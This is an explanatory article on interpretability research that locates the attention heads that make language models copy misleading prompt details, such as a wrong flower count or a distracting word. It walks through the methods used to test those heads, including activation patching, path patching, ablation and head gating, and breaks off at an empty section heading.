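# Finding the attention heads that make language models rely too heavily on prompts and nearby text

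## Attention heads, prompts and what counts as over-attention

A language model writes by predicting what comes next after the text it has received, one small piece at a time. That text, called the prompt, normally helps because it contains the question, the instructions and often the material for the answer. But words in a prompt can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it has better evidence available. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that take images as well as text. When a user shows the model an image of three waterlilies and asks how many there are, it answers three. When the user instead writes "Describe the four waterlilies", the same model describes four.

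Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside AI models, have traced errors like this one to particular attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, count 272 heads in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Surprisingly, a mistake can depend on only a few of them. To understand that claim, we need some idea of what a head does and a stricter definition of "relying too much on the prompt" than the phrase suggests.

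### How a transformer moves information between words

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about thirty in a model of seven or eight billion parameters.

At every token, the model keeps a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The total starts as the token's own vector, and each layer adds its output. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

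Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the running total. Researchers name heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so L11H15 is head 15 in layer 11 and L0H3 is head 3 in the first layer.

At any given token, a head computes two separate things: which tokens to draw on, and what to carry over from them. For the first, it compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each token up to that point. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and always sum to exactly one. For the second, the head applies a fixed transformation, learned in training, to the running total at each of those tokens, which gives a "value" vector for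 each. The head then mixes the value vectors in proportion to the weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, and oᵢ is what the head contributes at token i (after one more fixed transformation that fits it to the residual stream). Attention weights are unreliable as explanations mostly because an attention heatmap shows only A, while the head's contribution depends just as much on v.

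### What the prompt contains

For the model, a prompt is one long sequence. A typical vision-language prompt has these parts, in this order:

| Part of the input | In the waterlily example |
|---|---|
| Start token | A marker with no meaning of its own, the same in every prompt |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Image tokens | The picture of three waterlilies, as several hundred vectors |
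| User message | "Describe the four waterlilies" |
| Reply so far | Whatever the model has already written, such as "The image shows" |

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that follow this template. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, and another component maps them into the space of the word vectors so that the heads can process both in the same way. The paper uses "system tokens" to mean everything before the image, including the start token. A text-only model has the same layout without the image.

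The last row of the table matters because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. Once "four" has appeared in the reply, the model can draw on two copies of the mistake when it writes each later token.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Some heads do a simple job. A previous-token head, for example, gives most of its weight to the token just before the current one and copies information about that token to the current position. The copy becomes useful when a second head, in a later layer, uses it.

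Elhage and colleagues found such pairs in toy transformers with two layers and no MLPs. In a text of the form "A B ... A", the previous-token head adds a trace of A to the running total at B. When the model reaches the second A, the head in the later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches any token carrying a trace of A, so it gives B a large weight. Its output then raises the score of B as the next token, which makes the model more likely to repeat what followed A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads favour the continuation "sat on the mat".

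Olsson and colleagues test whether a head is an induction head by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's score. Random tokens are a good test because the model can't rely on memorised phrases.

It is less clear how much of a model's use of context depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but their evidence that induction heads account for most of it in large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that set the induction heads' outputs to zero while models learned artificial token sequences from their prompts. Accuracy fell to chance in models of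 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and fell sharply but stayed above chance in a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little effect.

An induction head could produce the waterlily error in some replies. If the reply has reached "In this picture, the", a literal induction head would make "four" more likely, because "four" came right after an earlier "the". If the reply has reached "I can see", there is no earlier "see" to match, so the head would have nothing to copy. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that tokens become more probable merely because they appeared earlier in the prompt, even with no matching lead-in. Literal induction is therefore at most part of the explanation when models repeat their prompts.

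### Over-attention as an effect on the answer

Over-attention is most usefully defined by its effect on the answer. A model over-attends to a stretch of text when relying on that text makes its answer worse. We can show this by reducing the reliance and finding that the answer improves.

For the waterlilies, a researcher would weaken the influence of "four" and leave everything else alone. If the reply changes from four to three, the model was over-attending to "four". If the reply stays the same, the attention on that word was not what caused the error, however large it was. And if the reply turns to nonsense, the intervention has damaged something the model needed. (Researchers intervene by replacing, removing or rescaling what heads contribute, and compare the result with the same treatment of random heads, because almost any disturbance will change a few answers.)

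The test only works if the model could have answered correctly. If it would have miscounted the flowers anyway, the error can't be attributed to the prompt, so *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* keeps only images whose objects the model counts correctly when the question is neutral. The correct answer must also be a fact that the prompt cannot change. "Describe four waterlilies" might be a request to imagine some, in which case a model that described four would just be following the instruction. The experimental prompts therefore include the words "in the image".

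Chan and colleagues use a related pair of definitions for whole parts of the input. Attention to a part is insufficient if increasing it improves performance, and redundant if removing all of it either does no harm or helps. Redundancy is the weaker condition because it includes the common case in which a stretch of text receives attention that neither helps nor harms performance.

### Large weights that do little

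Because the weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. A token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer. System tokens in vision-language models often receive more than 70%, according to earlier work that Chan and colleagues cite.

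Sink tokens tend to have very small value vectors, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) documents for several kinds of model. A large attention weight on these tokens therefore does not show that a model relies too heavily on its system prompt. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the start token, whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 to "four", whose value vector has length 10. The start token then contributes a vector of length 0.045 and "four" contributes one of length 1, so "four" has more than twenty times the influence on the head's output despite having a ninth of the weight.

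The usual explanation is that the sink gives the head a way to do nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that if all the weight is on the sink, the head's output equals the sink's value vector, so the head adds exactly nothing only if that vector is zero. The explanation fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that induction heads attended to the first token whenever they found no earlier copy of the current one. It also fits the survey's report that changing the softmax formula to let the weights sum to less than one cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

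Sok and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a single head that gave most of its attention to the start token (a sink head) barely changed accuracy, with some exceptions in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But when they pruned many of that model's strongest sink heads together, at a ratio of 25%, its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%.

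Attention weights are also a poor guide to which heads are inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads across 14 models. On average, they could zero out more than 12% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. The size of a head's output was the best guide for most models, and first-token attention alone missed more than 7% of heads that were inactive. Whether a head is inactive can also depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that attend to the start token most of the time and become active when a particular kind of token appears.

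Sinks could still be harmful. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that they also form on uninformative image patches, and points to recent analysis arguing that the first token carries structured, global information that shapes the output. Chan and colleagues worry that a sink might do damage even if it contributes nothing itself, because it takes attention weight away from the image and the question. Finding out whether sinks do this damage requires an intervention rather than a heatmap.

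A head can attend strongly to a meaningful word and still have little effect on the answer by itself. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint such as "I think the answer is B". They identified heads whose strongest attention usually fell on the letter of the hinted option. In two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, undoing the hint's effect on any one of these heads corrected almost no answers. Some of the attention may also be a result of the model leaning towards an answer, rather than a cause. With no hint in the prompt, comparable heads in two other model families attended most to a given wrong letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model went on to choose that letter, compared with 4% where the model answered correctly.

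### Influential heads with no readable pattern

A head can also matter more than its attention pattern suggests. A previous-token head looks unremarkable on a heatmap because it attends to the preceding token at every position, but removing it prevents the downstream induction head from locating its target. A head's influence includes everything that later heads do with its output, which its own attention pattern doesn't show.

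The waterlily heads are even harder to interpret. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* examines the most influential head in each of three open models. The head attends mostly to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision, to both text and image in Qwen2-VL, and almost entirely to the image in Janus-Pro, where the heatmap would make it look like a head that keeps the model's answers faithful to the image. None of the three shows a clear peak on the number. Yet each model reports the true count far more often when a small set of heads that includes this one is switched off. One plausible reason is that other heads redistribute their attention after the removal, but the experiments did not trace this.

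The definition is based on reliance because a model can depend on "four" through a chain of heads in which the decisive head gives the word little attention weight.

### Useful reading of the prompt

A model must use the prompt "Describe the four waterlilies" to identify the task as description and the subject as flowers. Only the word "four" causes harm, and copying it would be correct if the picture did show four waterlilies.

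Context that looks irrelevant can also help. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence before it about Russian being the main language of Russia, the top continuations shifted to Spanish. The added sentence shows what kind of answer is wanted without containing the answer itself, and a filter that removed "irrelevant" text would have removed it.

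An intervention that reduces attention to part of a prompt needs testing on prompts where that part is correct. Gupta and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-2-2b. Cutting attention to the user's hint to a tenth of its normal strength removed 75% of the wrong answers that bad hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that good hints had added.

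## How researchers test whether a head causes a behaviour

To test whether a head caused a mistake, researchers change what it does while the model is running and check whether the answer changes. They may replace the head's output with its output from another prompt, remove the output, reduce the head's attention to particular words, or use an optimiser to search for a set of heads to switch off.

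### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one head's output with the output the same head produced on a different prompt. For the waterlilies, a researcher could pair "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" with "Describe the three waterlilies in the image" and keep the picture the same. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

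1. Run the model on the "three" prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the "four" prompt and record the probabilities of "four" and "three" at the point where the reply is about to give the number.
3. Run it on the "four" prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head, say L11H15, with the output saved in step 1. All later layers then work from the changed running total.

The researcher repeats step 3 for each remaining head. For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes a total of 1,024 patched runs per pair of prompts, one for each head.

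To measure the result, most studies compare two candidate answers:

d = log P(wrong) − log P(right) = logit(wrong) − logit(right)

A logit is the score a token gets before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The two expressions are equal because softmax divides both answers by the same total. A head's effect is then the change in d:

effect = d before patching − d after patching

Here is an example with invented numbers.

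| Run | P("four") | P("three") | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" prompt | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 |
| "Four" prompt | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| "Four" prompt with one head patched | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The head's effect is 1.10 − 0 = 1.10. Zhang and Nanda also divide the effect by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs, which is 3.18 here. That gives 0.35, so this head accounts for about a third of the gap.

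Accuracy would be a poor measure for this search because many heads shift the model's preference between answers without changing its top answer. Probability can miss heads that push against the right answer when that answer is already unlikely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The probability measure missed one of the two heads known to push against the right answer, while the logit difference found both.

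The logit difference can mislead too, because it falls whenever a patch damages the model enough to flatten its predictions (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If patching had left "four" and "three" at 0.01 each, d would also be 0 and the effect would also be 1.10. Checking the two probabilities separately can reveal such damage. In the invented example, "three" rose from 0.20 to 0.40, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

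The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a head's output from the "four" prompt into the "three" run to see whether the error appears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can find different heads. Suppose two heads carry the word "four" and either is enough to cause the mistake. Repairing one of them in the "four" run doesn't fix the answer, because the other still carries the wrong number, but inserting the wrong output into one of them in the "three" run does cause the mistake. If the mistake needs both heads, repairing either one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't cause the mistake.

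### The choice of prompts

Patching can only find heads that behave differently on the two prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence locates the parts that represent the language and may miss those that recall the fact.

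This is a problem for research on over-attention. A head might make the model favour text over the image whatever number the text contains. Its output may then be nearly identical for "three" and "four", so swapping the outputs does nothing and the head goes undetected. A neutral prompt such as "Describe the waterlilies in the image" might expose the head, but that prompt is one word shorter, so the tokens no longer line up for the swap.

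The choice of which word to change can affect which heads the test finds. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda tried to rediscover these heads by patching one head at a time. They found only one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" and measured the logit difference, but they found all three with almost every version of the method when they changed the two names in the opening clause instead.

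Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key word instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because the noise seems to disturb the heads as well as hide the word. On normal sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

With vision-language models, a researcher can keep the words fixed and change the picture. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) asked the same question (for example, whether one object is left or right of another) about two images with the objects' positions swapped. They kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly both times. If a model answers "left" for both images, it is guessing or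 defaulting to one answer, and patching between the runs would reveal nothing about how it processes the picture. They also balanced the answers so that a head that raises the probability of "left" whatever the image shows wouldn't stand out.

Even with a well-matched pair of prompts, patching can falsely flag heads when the examples inside a prompt contradict each other, according to *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026).

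### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's total influence, including effects that pass through later heads. This makes it useful for testing whether a head matters, but less useful for finding out how. For example, a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it may both show large effects, with no sign that the first works through the second.

Path patching separates these routes by changing a head's output only for a chosen recipient. Wang and colleagues introduced it, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it in terms of senders, receivers and frozen components. To test whether head A acts through a later head B, a researcher would:

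1. Run the original prompt with A's output replaced by its output from the other prompt, holding the other heads at their original outputs, and save what B receives.
2. Run the original prompt again with A restored, give B the saved input, and let everything after B respond normally.
3. Measure the change in d, as before.

If the answer changes, A influences it through B. The recipient can also be the model's final output, in which case the test isolates A's direct effect and excludes any effect that passes through later heads.

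A small equation makes the difference from activation patching clearer. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, write a two-layer network as if it had four separate copies of its input:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Here f₀ and f₁ are the two layers, and in an ordinary run all four x's are the same. The first layer appears twice because its output goes both to the second layer and straight to the end. Activation patching on f₀ changes x₃ and x₁ together. Path patching can change x₃ alone, which tests only the first layer's effect through the second.

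Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards through GPT-2 small. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and found the name movers. Then they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four, which steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name "John". An attention map alone would have been confusing, because these four heads attend mostly to "John", the wrong answer.

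Path patching can also show how incomplete an explanation is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook two-head account of induction in a two-layer model with no MLPs. They used a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. The textbook account scored 28.2%, so its routes explained some of the behaviour but left out most of it, even in such a small model. Allowing extra routes through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%.

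### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation is simpler because it needs no second prompt. The researcher removes a head's contribution by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many texts (mean ablation), then compares the model's answers with and without the head.

Setting a head's output to zero may do more than remove the information it carries. Suppose one component of the output is always between 4 and 6, and later layers have learned to work with a value of about 5, much as if it were a constant. Setting it to 0 moves it five times as far from its average as it ever goes in normal use, and puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Errors may then come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the lost information. Setting the component to its average of 5 removes only what varies from text to text. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy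 in practice and used means instead.

Using the mean, however, requires choosing which texts to average over, because whatever those texts have in common remains in the average. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that one name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Their original sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over those would have kept that information. A waterlily study that averaged only over prompts with inflated counts would have the same problem. Stöhr and colleagues compute separate averages for image and text tokens because heads respond to the two so differently.

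Choices like these affect the results of many intervention studies, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave them implicit. Still, zero ablation is reasonable when the aim is practical. A developer who plans to switch off heads in a working model needs to know how the model behaves with them off, including any effects of the strange state this puts it in.

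Coding mistakes can matter even more. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, a researcher must zero its slice before the mixing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a slice afterwards, which removes part of every head's output. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty and correct versions gave almost unrelated scores (a correlation of 0.057), and their five most important heads had none in common.

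### Attention scaling

Ablation removes everything a head does, so if the head carries useful information about the flowers as well as the word "four", both disappear. Attention scaling is narrower because it weakens only the head's attention to chosen tokens.

Softmax gives each token a weight in proportion to the exponential of its score, so adding log λ to the score multiplies that exponential by λ. Because the weights must still sum to one, chosen tokens with a combined weight of a get a new weight of:

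a′ = λa / (λa + 1 − a)

With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.04. The effect is much weaker on a head that attends to almost nothing else, where a weight of 0.95 falls only to about 0.66. "A tenth of the normal strength" can therefore reduce attention by very different amounts in different heads. A λ of 0 blocks the tokens completely.

Of the methods here, this one matches the definition of over-attention most closely, because it reduces the head's reliance on one stretch of text and leaves its other functions in place. However, the attention weight taken from "four" goes to the other tokens, so an improvement might come from the extra attention to them. Earlier layers may also have copied "four" to other positions, where a later head can pick up the wrong number even when its attention to the word itself is scaled down.

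### Learning which heads to switch off

Testing heads one by one is slow, and testing combinations quickly becomes impossible. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, before we consider any larger sets. Differentiable masking turns the search into an optimisation problem. Each head h gets a gate mₕ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and gradient descent adjusts the gates while the model's own parameters stay fixed. A typical loss for correcting an error is:

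L(m) = −Σ log P(right answer | prompt, m) + c Σₕ (1 − mₕ)

The first term is small when the gated model gives the right answers. The second, the sparsity term, adds c for each head that the mask switches off. With c = 0.1, switching off a head lowers the total only if it reduces the first term by more than 0.1. The researcher then rounds each gate to 0 or 1 and tests the resulting set.

Training all the gates together can find sets of heads that matter jointly, but it may miss them. Gradient descent follows the effects of small changes, and slightly closing the gate on one of two redundant heads may have no effect. A mask also has one adjustable number per head, so with few training prompts, training could select a set of heads whose removal makes the model output "three" more often for some unrelated reason.

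Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zero out random subsets of heads, record the accuracy each time, and fit a regression that estimates each head's contribution and pushes most estimates to zero. This needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than removing heads one by one. In models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing five heads found this way lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% and left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. But the regression treats head effects as roughly additive and any interaction between heads as noise.

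Neither a single mask nor a list of regression scores explains why a gate ended up where it did. A gate might stay open because the head helps, or because closing it makes no difference. Causal head gating, from Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, separates these cases by fitting the gates under opposite pressures. The loss is:

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − r Σₕ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

Here y is the correct continuation of text x, and σ⁻¹ is a function that increases with the gate (clipped so that it can't dominate). The researchers first fit the gates with r = 0. Starting from those values, they fit them again with a positive r, which nudges gates open and gives G⁺, and with a negative r, which nudges them shut and gives G⁻. If a head matters, its gate moves less in response to r.

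| Role of the head | Gate when nudged open (G⁺) | Gate when nudged shut (G⁻) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: removing it hurts the task | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering: removing it helps | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: removing it changes little | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head responsible for over-attention should be classified as interfering on prompts that contain false details. Nam and colleagues studied general tasks in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax and common-sense questions, about 64% of heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating, while on mathematics just over half were facilitating. They then removed heads in order of score, and performance changed in the direction predicted for each role.

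However, the labels changed considerably when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit from ten random starting points. Across the ten fits, 84% of heads were labelled facilitating or interfering at least once, but those labelled interfering every time made up at most 1.3% of the heads in any model on any task. A list of "interfering" heads from a single fit is therefore weak evidence about individual heads, even if removing that whole set improves the answers.

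A contrastive version fits one set of gates to keep performance on one dataset and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used it to disable a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's ability to follow a written task description while keeping its ability to infer a task from examples. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with written instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. The two abilities separated less cleanly on some of the other tasks.

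### Effects that need several heads

Testing heads one at a time can miss a head that the intact model uses, because other heads may compensate when it is removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads performed the same function.

A related problem arises when researchers add up effects that they measured separately. Patching a head might change d by 0.5 on its own but by a different amount once another head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one head at a time reveals little about such interactions. When a researcher patches an early head, the network recomputes the later head's value in response, and when the researcher patches the later head, the early one keeps its original value. An interaction that appears only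 when both heads change independently is therefore nearly undetectable in either experiment.

They checked how serious this is by comparing single and joint patches on pairs of whole attention layers, in 185 runs on three models of up to nine billion parameters. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) with joint patches as with single ones. An interaction that single patches mostly miss can still be small. On the one connection between heads where they measured it directly, in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier heads altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. Single-head measurements may therefore often remain accurate when other heads are changed, but researchers who plan to switch off a set of heads should measure the effect of switching them all off together.

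In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long lists of two symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when one symbol became more common than the other. They then looked for sets of heads that passed two tests. Zeroing the heads' outputs should shrink the change in preference, and replacing those outputs with averages from the opposite kind of list should reproduce it. The second test is useful because zeroing heads can shrink the effect simply by disrupting the model, but disruption is unlikely to shift the preference by the right amount in the right direction. For one arrangement of the symbols, a single head removed 91% of the effect when zeroed and reproduced 97% of it when its outputs were replaced. For another, twelve heads together removed only 66% and reproduced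 only 76%.

### Controls

Random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers as the chosen heads, since damage in an early layer affects all the layers after it. Li and colleagues zeroed eight heads they had selected on symbol lists while the model judged which of two states had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, against 0.8 for random sets of the same size from the same layers. Random heads can also serve as a control when an intervention improves accuracy. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma-2-2B a pattern to complete with no examples to reveal the rule, and patched in the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%.

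Researchers also need to choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. Picking the largest of 1,024 noisy measurements favours lucky ones. If no head had any real effect and each measurement had a typical error of 0.1, the top head would still show an apparent effect of about 0.32. On new prompts that advantage would vanish. (Testing the heads on a different kind of prompt is a harder test, and concerns whether a head has a fixed role.)

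Huang combined these controls in a small experiment in which GPT-2 small had to complete repeated four-word sequences. Huang used half of the examples to choose the five heads that mattered most as candidates. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the candidates. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical on the two halves, so luck in the selection was not a problem here.

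To test whether the heads were specific to copying or generally important, Huang also measured the damage to simple arithmetic. Accuracy could not show this damage because the model already got every sum wrong, but the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. The candidate heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Heads can pass both the random-head and held-out tests and still be ones the model needs for many things.

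For over-attention, the most important comparison is with tasks where the model should use the prompt. A study should include prompts with true details, instructions that the model has to follow, and ordinary benchmarks, all with starting scores high enough for a drop to show. Without these tasks, researchers could mistake a model that has stopped using its prompt for one that has stopped relying on it too heavily.

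## Heads that repeat words from earlier in the prompt

A word that appears anywhere in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, even if it is unrelated to the question. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment and searched for the attention heads behind it. Later studies also find that a small share of heads accounts for much of the effect, but their results conflict with those of Niu and colleagues on whether each kind of question has its own heads. Repetition probably explains only part of the accuracy that models lose to distracting text.

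### How much an earlier word changes the prediction

Niu and colleagues measured entrainment in five models: GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They took their questions from LRE, a dataset of more than 10,000 facts grouped by relation, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour. For each question, they compared the model's predictions with and without a short text in front of it. Before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", for example, they could put any of four kinds of context:

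- a related true sentence ("On the inside, bananas are white.")
- an irrelevant true sentence ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.")
- one random word ("Promotion")
- a false sentence ("On the inside, bananas are green.")

In every model, the word from the context ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion") became more likely as the next word. These words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times likelier. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were:

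| Context | Probability of the context's word | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Related true sentence | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant true sentence | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| One random word | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Even after a thirtyfold increase, the word from an irrelevant sentence had an average probability of only a quarter of a percent, so it would rarely become the answer. A model can therefore show entrainment without over-attention, since it can raise the probability of a wrong word and still answer correctly. The related sentences even helped on average, as the sentence about Russian did in the Argentina example.

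False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". The false sentence is about Japan, so it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about Greece.

Model size also matters, in opposite ways for false sentences and random words. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a context raised the logit of its word in seven models from Cerebras-GPT, an older open family. Between the smallest model (111 million parameters) and the largest (13 billion), the effect of a false sentence fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the effect of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia family showed the same two trends.

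In the largest Cerebras model, a false sentence also had less effect than a related true one (2.30 against 3.90), the reverse of what Niu and colleagues found. This is probably because the false sentences in this study were about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. A larger model has learned the right answer better, which helps against a false claim about Germany but not against a stray word like "Calculator".

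### How entrainment differs from induction

Induction repeats an earlier word when the text before that word matches the current text. A single random word placed before the question has no such matching text, but it still became about ten times more likely in Llama-3.1-8B. Entrainment also depends more on meaning than induction does, because its strength varies with whether the context is true.

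However, the same heads may perform both induction and entrainment. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the matching lead-in from prompts while keeping the copied word, its position and the end of the prompt fixed. The heads they studied copied the word less strongly, but still copied it. Induction and entrainment are therefore better understood as two behaviours than as two separate groups of heads.

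Training text gives models a reason to acquire the habit. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted repetitions in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. An article that has mentioned Ottawa once will probably mention it again, so a model that raises the probability of "Ottawa" after seeing it will usually predict the article better. (Recency bias, a preference for whatever came last in the prompt, is a separate effect.)

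### The search for entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues used differentiable masking to look for the responsible heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate search for each of 15 relations. The loss rewarded a larger gap between the logits of the correct answer and the context's word. Depending on the relation, the search selected between 30 and 110 of the model's 1,024 heads (about 3% to 11%).

For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. On held-out questions with a distracting sentence, the word from the context was on average the 38th most likely next token in the intact model. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th in the intact model with no context. In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The intact model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth, and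 switching off the heads moved them to 53rd and 68th.

However, the intact model already ranked the correct capital first, with an average rank of 1.00 both with and without the distracting sentence. Switching off the heads removed an unwanted influence that had not been causing mistakes on this relation. The experiment is good evidence that the heads cause entrainment, but it provides little evidence about whether they cause wrong answers.

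Switching off the 36 heads appeared to do little harm on other tasks. Average accuracy on ten subjects from the MMLU exam fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although it fell by 4.9 points in virology and 4 in business ethics. Niu and colleagues also tested spelling correction and translation, where the model has to learn the task from examples in the prompt. On these tasks, the share of cases where the correct answer was outside the model's top three rose by at most 3 percentage points.

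The effect on factual questions is harder to judge. If we count only the model's top answer, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72.0% to 54.5%, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37.0% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because some questions have several right answers (apples can be red or green), so they instead check whether the correct answer is in the model's top three or top ten.

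### From single words to whole sentences

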